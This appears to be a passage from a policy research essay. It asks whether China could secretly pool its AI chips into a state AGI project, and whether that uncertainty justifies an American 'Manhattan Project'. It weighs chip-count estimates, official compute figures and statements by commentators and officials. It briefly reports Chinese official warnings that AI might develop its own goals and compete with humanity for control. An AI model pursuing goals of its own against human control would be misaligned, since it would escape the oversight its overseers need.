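The announcement also fits badly with Harithas's idea of a feint. The ministry's figure was several times higher than the target he suspected of being deliberately modest, though the comparison is rough because the two may use different numerical precision. A government that wanted to seem unthreatening would be unlikely to publish such a high figure. Calling the high figure a bluff and the low one a feint would make any figure count as evidence of deception.

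China has pooled some of its compute quite openly. The Balkan news site Mondo, in *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report on an AI system for scientific research that runs on a network of supercomputers linking more than 30 institutions. The system went into service on 23 December 2025, and Chinese media reported it early in the new year. Mondo presented it as China's answer to the Genesis Mission, which it called Trump's "Manhattan Project". The system runs about 100 kinds of scientific work for more than 1,000 users, which is very different from a single frontier training run.

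### The case for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, five months before the Commission's report. Kannegieter (2024) soon objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essay's prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

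Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should operate on the assumption that it will face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He was mainly making a forecast, though the line resembles Kuiken's advice to expect surprises. He expected China's leaders to recognize the importance of AGI as the technology improved and the money involved grew, which implies he thought they had not yet done so. He also wrote that he didn't know the Communist Party's intentions.

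Aschenbrenner predicted a mostly open mobilisation. He thought the largest clusters would eventually need about 100 gigawatts of power, which is more than 300 times what Colossus drew in March 2025. He expected China to outbuild the United States because it is much better at building power stations. Patel thought that a site of one or even ten gigawatts could blend into the landscape, but a 100-gigawatt site would be far harder to hide. The covert part of Aschenbrenner's forecast was that Chinese spies would steal the algorithms or the finished models from American laboratories.

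In a note about arms control in the essay, Aschenbrenner argued against relying on treaties to limit AI. He said a treaty would be unstable if a lead of only a few months could be decisive, because a country that secretly started a crash programme could gain a huge advantage. He didn't say that China had such a programme or that Washington would fail to see one. In one of his later scenarios, American officials learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen a model and is racing ahead with it.

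He argued for an American project in the chapter *IV. The Project*. He predicted that Washington would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He called this a descriptive claim, though he also called the project the only sane option. His reasons were that private laboratories can't keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command a technology with such military power, that competing companies will neglect safety, and that the democracies need a clear lead. He thought the need for security might be enough by itself. He also expected the leading American laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, and wanted the West to use every chip it could find, so the essay's plainest call for compute pooling is for American and allied chips.

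Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a project of this kind could work. For their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

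Harris and Harris worried more about Chinese spying on America than about activity in China that America can't see. American agencies can't legally spy on American companies, so the Chinese government might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. National security professionals told them that China might notice when an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. China could then steal what it needs, sabotage the laboratory in some deniable way, and hand the technology to its own leading companies to finish. China's hidden progress in this scenario depends on stolen work rather than hidden chips.

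They also pointed to Beijing's announced infrastructure investments of roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for Chinese prices. They thought these could be seen as a first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy, and they declared that the race was already on. That seems too quick, because an investment announcement shows that a government wants more infrastructure, which it could use for superintelligence or for thousands of ordinary businesses.

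They argued that going faster was not enough, because until the laboratories are secure, the United States has no lead to lose. China can take whatever the laboratories discover. They recommended starting on secure data centres immediately, whether or not Congress launched a national project, and said any such project should also disrupt similar projects by America's adversaries. If they are right about the spies, speeding up American research without better security would speed up Chinese research too.

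### What officials have said

Kuiken made his most direct statement about hidden Chinese progress on 19 May 2025, when he and Schriver discussed the Commission's 2024 recommendations at *Maintaining America's AI Edge* (2025), an event at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said that China was doing better than Americans thought, that he assumed its best work was "behind the curtain", and that Americans should always assume so.

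He also put the cost of the proposed AGI project at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, whereas the Commission's report had given no figure. That is roughly one and a half to four times the value of the hardware in Colossus. He said that some people in Washington fear setting off something like a nuclear arms race, but that one was basically already under way in AI.

Of these officials, Kuiken came closest to making a combined argument. He assumed that China was hiding its best work, and he wanted a national project and constant racing. But he said nothing about pooled chips or giant clusters. "Behind the curtain" could just mean models that Chinese companies have trained but not yet released. American companies have unreleased models too, and when Anthropic's Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, only selected partners got access. If Kuiken meant only this, his remark is probably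 true, but it isn't evidence of a secret state project.

His assumption has some expert support. After DeepSeek's success, the CSET researchers concluded that Washington and its allies had no reliable way to track Chinese work on AI. The researchers worried that Chinese organisations might reach AGI by routes that need less data and fewer chips. A country that found such a route would have less reason to pool its compute.

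Schriver, another member of the Commission, stressed a different policy from Kuiken's in response to DeepSeek. In the joint interview with Axios (2025), he called the company's results a "disclosure of Chinese capabilities", as though those capabilities had been hidden until then, and said the timing was helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls.

A month later, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, used the Manhattan Project comparison at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) hearing on 25 June. He said that the United States should pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and make it the country's highest strategic priority. He compared the race to superintelligence with the race against Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. As evidence, he cited China's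 new generating capacity, which was about eight times that of the United States in 2024, and he used it to argue against a budget bill that would have ended most tax credits for clean energy. His case relied on power stations, which are not secret, and did not involve a hidden cluster.

Torres asked one of the witnesses, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison. Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong, because private companies created frontier AI and still build it. He liked the idea of prioritizing energy and compute on American soil, so that developers could build the most powerful systems under full American security protection.

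Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", but he offered no evidence about Chinese compute, and he illustrated the danger with a clip from *The Matrix*. He proposed banning Chinese AI models in the federal government and requiring by law that AGI be aligned with human values. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was concerned with smuggled chips and promoted a bill that would require advanced chips to verify their location. Smuggling adds chips to China's total that sales records miss, but it doesn't show whether anyone has gathered them for one project.

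Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, came closer to arguing from what Americans don't know. He feared that worries about AI would slow the United States too much, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. That suspicion has not held up well, because China's internet regulator warned in the 2025 version of its AI safety framework that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Chinese officials might not act on such warnings, but they are discussing the risks in public.

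The third witness at the hearing, which was about why the United States must lead, was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. He wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but he also said that Washington should consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, provided that the two sides could verify what they agreed.

In September 2026, President Trump posted that the United States was leading China and everyone else in AI and would continue to do so, Mint reported. Chinese researchers told the same reporters that they were months or more behind. Trump may still want to go faster, but he is arguing from American strength rather than from fear that China is secretly ahead.

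### Anthropic and the visible gap

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, doesn't say that China is pooling compute in secret, or that it could. It warns that China could catch up with the United States by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year, one in which the United States has a large lead and one in which the two countries are neck and neck.

Anthropic's claims are about the present, and it thinks most of the evidence is public. It says Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they keep up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation). It calls the evasion of American controls an open secret. It cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, and a Financial Times report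 that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia. Beijing would struggle to pool the chips in Southeast Asia because they are outside China.

Anthropic's paper compares the total compute available to each country but doesn't address Harithas's concern, which is how much of China's total the state could give to a single laboratory. Harithas would say that total compute is the wrong measure. Anthropic could reply that it recommends the same policy as he does, since reducing China's total also limits the largest possible pool.

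Anthropic wants Washington to tighten export controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it prefers to a close race because companies would then feel pressure to release models with fewer safety checks. It doesn't ask for a national project. It warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line, though it uses the word itself. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in these controls, but many people without that interest also support them.

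Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used rivalry with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Torres used the same rivalry to argue for clean-energy tax credits. Since the argument can support so many policies, it isn't surprising that people who agree about the Chinese threat want different ones.

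No one in the table below argues that America needs a Manhattan Project because China may be pooling compute in secret. Someone else may well have, since Congress holds many hearings on China and officials may make the argument in classified briefings.

| Source | Claim about China | Kind of claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, June 2024 | China will mobilise openly and steal American algorithms; a treaty-breaker could start a secret crash programme | Forecast of intention; ability, for the treaty-breaker | A US government project is coming and is the only sane option |
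| Patel, autumn 2024 | Xi could send all chips to one site and outsiders might not notice; China has not done it | Ability | Export controls, especially on chipmaking machinery |
| Harithas, CSIS, around the end of 2024 | China will probably centralise compute and might hide it; the US may learn of advances one to two years late | Ability and forecast of intention | Export controls and industrial policy, no crash programme |
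| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | Chinese spies have penetrated American laboratories; public investment may signal a national strategy | Present fact and inferred intention | Secure the laboratories now and prepare for a possible national project |
| Kuiken, in The Washington Times, May 2025 | China's best work is "behind the curtain" | Assumption about present fact | A national AGI project and constant racing |
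| Torres, at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, June 2025 | China is racing for superintelligence and building far more power capacity | Present fact | Manhattan Project urgency and more energy |
| The Star, April 2026 | China may have a "dark pool" of compute | Present fact, from figures that don't match | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Chinese laboratories lack compute and rely on smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation | Present fact | Tighter controls, action against distillation, AI exports |

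## How much compute could China pool, and how uncertain is the figure?

China probably had AI chips equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s in the country at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad. One national project might have been able to use between 0.7 and 1.4 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the time, so pooling could have brought China close to the compute of a single American developer, though the gap has probably grown since. All of these numbers are rough. Estimates of China's total vary by a factor of about three, and the size of its largest single project is much less certain.

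### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk tried in 2026 to count every AI chip that Chinese organisations could use. He divided them into four groups:

| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
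| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

These add up to about 2.8 million, and Zakaria gives a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. He trusts the first row most, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The figure for Chinese-made chips relies partly on company reports and partly on advertised speeds that outsiders haven't been able to check. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are educated guesses. Zakaria got most of them from simulations, which pick a plausible value at random for each unknown, work out the total and repeat this many thousands of times. He raised his estimate for smuggling in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after news broke of the Supermicro criminal case.

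The overall range is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four groups' low and high figures, so the true total would reach 4.8 million only if Zakaria had badly underestimated all four groups.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, which it describes as roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, presumably excluding rented chips. Zakaria's first three rows add up to 1.8 million, which is close, but the two counts aren't independent because Zakaria took many of his sales figures from Epoch AI.

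Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. Google alone owned about 5 million. The estimate leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and it covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an older Epoch AI split of about 70% for the United States and 15% for China. That split seems to describe large AI clusters, not all chips sold, so China's share hasn't necessarily fallen by two-thirds, although Epoch AI does think it has been falling.

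Harithas's paper for CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (One heading gives China 4.8 million, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.) These figures are easy to misread because they count chips, not H100-equivalents. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and a planned successor, weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and an H20 does only about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100.

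At Zakaria's conversion rates, Harithas's 4.6 million chips would equal about 1.9 million H100s. This adds to the apparent agreement between estimates, though partly by luck. Harithas counted 790,000 A800s and H800s, slightly weakened chips that Nvidia sold to China before October 2023, while Zakaria counted fewer than 240,000. Harithas also left out smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of Zakaria's total for chips inside China.

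### Counting the work

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China's AI services and laboratories need, then converted that into a number of chips. He began with inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, recommend videos or recognise faces. By his estimate, all inference in China keeps the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s busy at any moment. Installed inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so China needs the equivalent of about 431,000 H100s for inference.

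For training, Corvino started from DeepSeek's disclosure that the main training run for its V3 model used 2.8 million chip-hours. He added 50% because he suspected that Chinese laboratories understate their compute. He then estimated how many runs about twenty companies and state bodies carry out in a year, with allowances for failed experiments and other kinds of model. The total was 298 million H100-hours, enough to occupy 128,000 H100s for four months a year.

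Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which Corvino called the minimum China could have. To estimate everything China has bought, he assumed that only 20% of it is in use at any time, with the rest in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. The result would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

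Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and ChinaTalk suggested that the match might mean they were on the right track. The match is weak confirmation, because the 20% comes from conversations and a commonly used range rather than a measurement. Corvino would have got 3.7 million with 15% and 2.2 million with 25%. He warned that both of them could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

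The last step also seems to contain a mistake. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it already includes idle chips (inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs). By his figures, the work under way at an average moment needs only about 270,000 H100s, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million. His 2.8 million would hold if the 20% meant the share of chips put into service, but he doesn't define it that way.

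The two counts also cover somewhat different chips, since Corvino's 20% refers to chips China has purchased and more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

Counting workloads is also a poor way to find a secret project. Corvino allowed 45,000 H100s for surveillance, military and industrial systems together, and he trusted this number least because military AI leaves almost no public trace. His list would miss a hidden training run, and the chips running it would look idle. He assumes that most of China's fleet is idle, so someone who already suspected a secret project could attribute some of those chips to it. A much more ordinary explanation is that the chips are still in crates or in half-finished data centres.

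### What the official exaflops mean

The "6,000 times" headline in the story that The Star reprinted implies a total of about 0.3 exaflops for the Chinese machines on the Top500 list, compared with the industry ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops. The list measures speed on 64-bit calculations, the high-precision kind needed to simulate weather or nuclear weapons. An H100 performs these at about 0.067 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), so the Chinese machines on the list together had the 64-bit capacity of fewer than 5,000 H100s.

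AI models can use much shorter numbers. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision, according to Nvidia's specifications, so 1,882 exaflops would equal about 1.9 million H100s. That is close to the outside estimates for chips inside China. If the ministry had used 8-bit precision, the number of H100s would be half that.

China's reported 1,882 exaflops of intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026 is almost certainly a 16-bit figure. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) doesn't state the precision, but the official figures before and after it are marked "FP16", the usual label for 16-bit calculations. The ministry announced 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and the National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report*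 marks the same number as FP16. Xinhua (2026) marks the end-of-June total of 2,185 exaflops the same way. That total is consistent with Tao's 16-bit figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 and the 177% growth Xinhua reported over the following year.

| Date | Official AI compute in exaflops | H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
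| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The September figure comes from a Chinese computing conference, as reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). It has no stated precision, but it is consistent with the rest of the series.

The ministry's official total for the end of 2025 is about 10% below Zakaria's count of chips inside China. This agreement is better evidence than the match between Zakaria and Corvino, because the ministry presumably counts what data centres report, while Zakaria counts what chip companies sell. But it isn't clear whether data centres report smuggled chips, or whether the ministry adds up the chips' theoretical top speeds, which they rarely reach.

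The growth since then is harder to explain. The ministry's total rose by about a million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, more than all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Imports may account for some of the increase. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the US allowed limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that China let DeepSeek buy Nvidia's H200. The ministry may also have started counting data centres it had missed. Without a breakdown, the 2.6 million for September is less trustworthy than the figure for the end of 2025.

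Harithas made a similar mistake about precision, but in America's favour. He compared China's target of 300 exaflops with 2.21 million H100s in American laboratories, counted each H100 as 4 petaflops, and found a thirtyfold gap. An H100 reaches 4 petaflops only at 8-bit precision and with sparsity, a shortcut that most training can't use. At 16-bit precision without sparsity, it reaches 0.99 petaflops, and the gap would be about sevenfold if China's target was also a 16-bit figure.

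### How much could one project use?

A national project could not use the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at least for a training run at home. The Chinese government could not requisition foreign data centres, so the most it could pool at the end of 2025 was the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country. Zakaria thought that distance made the rented chips unusable for large-scale training, but that seems too strong, because a Chinese company could carry out a whole run inside one data centre in Malaysia.

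Some of those chips were already in use. Corvino estimates that the government would have to leave about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference to keep China's chatbots, video apps and business software running. It could choose the chips least useful for training. H20s are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory, which suits inference, and China's H20s amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents. Chips from smaller Chinese makers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, add another 204,000. These two groups would cover almost all of the existing services and leave about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the project.

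The remaining chips include about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei Ascends and about 670,000 of Nvidia chips, most of them smuggled. The two kinds don't work well together because they run on different software. In a report on computing services, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, lists mismatched chips in different regions and slow networks among the main constraints on Chinese AI computing. A single training run would therefore probably use only one kind, or about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. The project could still use the other kind for experiments or for producing training data.

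Even 0.7 million Chinese H100-equivalents would probably achieve less than 0.7 million real H100s, because the unit compares chips only on their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each, one with about 1.5 million mostly powerful chips and the other with about 7 million mostly weak ones. The second country does worse for three main reasons. Its older chips can't work with 4-bit numbers, which let newer chips calculate about twice as fast as they do at 8 bits. Weak chips also have slower memory, so they spend more time waiting for data. Huawei's 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Finally, the second country has to split each model across more chips, and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one.

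China has the same problem as the second imaginary country, though less severely. By Zakaria's estimate, its legally bought and Chinese-made chips number about 4.4 million and have the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s, so the average chip has less than a third of the power of an H100. The smuggled chips are much better, but Nvidia won't service them, and Zakaria wasn't sure how many could work in large clusters. Domestic chips have also been prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

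The state also owns only some of the hardware. ChinaTalk's *China’s weird chip surplus explained* summarises findings by the Chinese magazine Caijing that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course to invest more than 130 billion yuan in 2024. State telecom companies planned to invest 84.5 billion, and local governments and state firms had spent at least 27.5 billion by October. This spending covers much more than AI chips, but it suggests that private companies own half or more of the stock. Beijing could probably take their chips, but doing so would cripple the companies that make China's best models. If it used only state-owned chips, it might have half the pool or less, and many of those chips would be in the wrong places. The academy found in 2025 that use was especially uneven at data centres led by local governments, and that training a large model from scratch requires a high-end cluster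 of at least 10,000 chips.

China had 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, and 52 by September 2026. Many are in different cities. The official *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* aims to connect most of the country's public computing power by 2028, but the connection it describes is for routing jobs, not joint training.

### Compared with one American developer

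Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. So OpenAI had nearly as much compute as there was in all of China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports an estimate consistent with this. A Chinese pool of 1.4 million would have been about four-fifths the size of OpenAI's.

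But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. The Chinese pool already excludes the chips needed for existing services, so it is fairer to compare it with the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for research and training. A Chinese project with 1.4 million would have had well over that, and one with 0.7 million would have had about 80% of it. On raw numbers, then, it was still plausible at the end of 2025 that pooling could let one Chinese project match a leading American developer, though these numbers don't account for weaker chips and poor connections.

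It looks less plausible for late 2026. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If its compute only triples, it will end the year with about 5.2 million H100-equivalents, perhaps 2.6 million of them for research and training. This is an extrapolation because Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers stop at the end of 2025.

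China's official total for September was 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If the same proportions were usable as before, a pool would have about 2 million, or 1 million if it used chips from only one of the two chipmakers. A pool would therefore have between 40% and 80% of the compute OpenAI might have for research and training. If OpenAI's compute has only doubled, the larger pool would still exceed it, so parity is possible. But China's AI services have been growing too. In one of Corvino's scenarios for 2026, inference grows fivefold. Existing services would then need more than 2 million H100-equivalents, and Beijing could assemble a large pool only by shutting many of them down.

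The comparison with single clusters is worse for China. Harithas was right that China had enough chips to match the largest training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000. He thought China might also keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and perhaps to a million. If leading clusters have kept doubling in performance every nine months since Colossus reached 200,000 chips in March 2025, the largest in late 2026 would be equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. To match that, China would need nearly all of its Huawei chips or nearly all of its Nvidia chips, and it would have to make dozens of sites work as one cluster.

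China's public projects are much smaller. The 100,000 cards in Sugon 8000 are equivalent to about 17,000 H100s if they are as weak as the Hygon chips in Zakaria's count, or about 77,000 if they are as strong as Huawei's 910C. Exame reports that the ministry's plan to 2030 allows for clusters of up to 100,000 cards for the most ambitious work. But larger sites are on the way. Envision, a green technology company, opened an AI data centre in Inner Mongolia in August with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a completed site of that size could in principle power a pooled project, though the project would still need the chips.

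The United States could pool its compute too. The five American developers in Epoch AI's dataset together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and they used less than a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of the compute lies outside the top laboratories.

### Which uncertainty is largest?

Zakaria's ranges for chips inside China run from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to about 3 million, a factor of less than three. The true total is unlikely to be far higher, because Chinese factories are short of memory, foreign chipmakers report their sales, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the American giants.

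The size of the largest project is much less certain. Corvino's estimate of 128,000 H100-equivalents for training is split among about twenty organisations, so a typical large Chinese laboratory may train its models on a few tens of thousands. One project could have used at most about 1.4 million at the end of 2025. These figures differ by a factor of twenty or more, so how concentrated the compute is remains the largest quantifiable uncertainty. There is also less research on it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five American developers and so far no Chinese ones.

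Uncertainty about what the compute is used for can't be expressed as a range. The ministry reports a utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). If this rate applied to AI chips, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have been busy in June 2026. A few months earlier, Corvino could identify work for fewer than 300,000. But the rate also covers ordinary computing, and the report doesn't define it. The ministry is probably measuring something looser, such as the share of capacity that customers have booked, though a suspicious analyst might conclude that more than a million H100-equivalents were working on something secret.

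Better chip counts would reveal little about what the chips are used for. Suppose American analysts found a Chinese cluster with 500,000 H100-equivalents and knew exactly which chips it contained. It could be used to train Alibaba's next commercial model, serve hundreds of millions of chatbot users, or run a state AGI project, and the building would look much the same from outside.

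## Does not knowing justify racing?

Patel, Harithas, Aschenbrenner and Kuiken each supply part of an argument that none of them makes in full. At its strongest, it goes like this:

1. China has enough AI chips to match a leading American developer.
2. The Chinese state could pool them in one project.
3. It could keep the project secret until the United States had no time to respond.
4. It may want to.
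5. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
6. An American crash programme would prevent that loss.

Therefore the United States should race now.

Given China's stock of chips, the first step was plausible at the end of 2025, but it has become less so since. The next three steps claim only that something could happen, and none is absurd, but the decision to race depends on how likely they are together. Someone who gave pooling, secrecy and intention a 60% chance each, assuming each time that the earlier steps were true, would put the chance of a secret project at only about 22%. Whether that is enough to justify racing depends on how much the United States would lose and how much of that loss racing would prevent.

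### Could the state pool the chips and hide the project?

A country can have many chips without having a large cluster. In *The State of Chinese AI*, from November 2024, Gwern argued that American export controls work mainly by stopping anyone in China from building one large, well-connected data centre and devoting it to a single model for months. He guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but in lots of a dozen here and a thousand there. He was deliberately presenting an extreme case, and said he didn't believe all of it too strongly.

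The state can end scattered ownership by ordering that chips be pooled, but the order won't make them work together. DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and software limits when it turned to Huawei's Ascend platform, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). A state project could assign Huawei's own engineers to these problems, and China has opened much larger clusters since Gwern wrote. So pooling is probably feasible, but it would take time and provide less computing power than the chip count suggests.

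Experts disagree about how hard it would be to hide an advanced AI project. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a project to build superintelligence would be extremely hard to hide, because it would need massive data centres that foreign intelligence could easily spot. Irene Zhang, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), thinks hiding a frontier model would be quite easy. Satellites can't show which chips are in a building or how busy they are, and companies all over China are training AI anyway. Both views could be right, since foreign intelligence could spot a data centre without knowing what it is for.

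People are probably harder to hide than chips. Zhang points out that China has few star AI researchers, that they form a close circle, and that many have worked or studied abroad. If fifty of them stopped publishing, someone would presumably ask why. She imagines the state getting around this by absorbing part of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), a leading Chinese AI company, while the rest keeps releasing ordinary models. This would be good cover, but many people at a commercial company would have to keep the secret.

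The argument for racing also requires a secret Chinese project to stay hidden until it has AGI or something close to it. A project that stayed hidden for only its first three months wouldn't be much of a problem for the United States, which would still have time to respond.

### Does Beijing want such a project?

The best-known evidence against a Chinese crash programme is weaker than it looks. In a 2024 comment, Gwern summed up what Steve Hsu had heard in China as no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race. On his own podcast, Hsu described a "quiet confidence" among scientists, investors and technologists that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. But he also said that the government had national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and stay abreast of AI, and that China wouldn't fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence. When he discussed AI,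 he neither described a crash programme nor ruled one out, so the flat denial seems to be Gwern's. Hsu also said he couldn't share everything he had learned.

Staying abreast is compatible with the "fast follow" strategy described in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. According to the essay, China accepts being one or two years behind for about a decade while it catches up on chips. Meanwhile, it smuggles and copies what it can, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than America does. Its author, Scott Alexander, infers that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because a two-year American lead would frighten them much more if they did. He drew mostly on private conversations.

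Most official documents from 2026 fit this picture. The five-year plan that the legislature passed in March calls for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader objected that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose" AI. Another noted that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, found the reference notable but saw no sharp break with earlier policy, which was mainly about spreading AI through the economy. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is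 Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone "remarkably subdued".

VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reported that in October the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that again promoted wider use of AI in industry, along with monitoring to keep it under control. The guidelines also discourage duplicate investment, which could eventually leave China with fewer, larger AI projects, though that would still be very different from one secret project.

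But Chinese interest in AGI does seem to be growing. Earlier in the year, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* found AGI a less common topic among Chinese developers, with exceptions such as the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The same month Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down. Leaders who believe its warning have a reason to be careful, but they also understand why being first might matter. The article makes Alexander's inference look weaker than when he drew it, though some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

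The strongest evidence for the worried side is about chips. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes reported in November 2026 that the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had run a covert campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips. Their sources were anonymous current and former officials from several governments. A team that reports directly to the minister helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips. In January, Xi told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that Xi set up in 2023, coordinates the wider effort. According to HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, the commission outranks ordinary ministries, and its budget and plans are not public.

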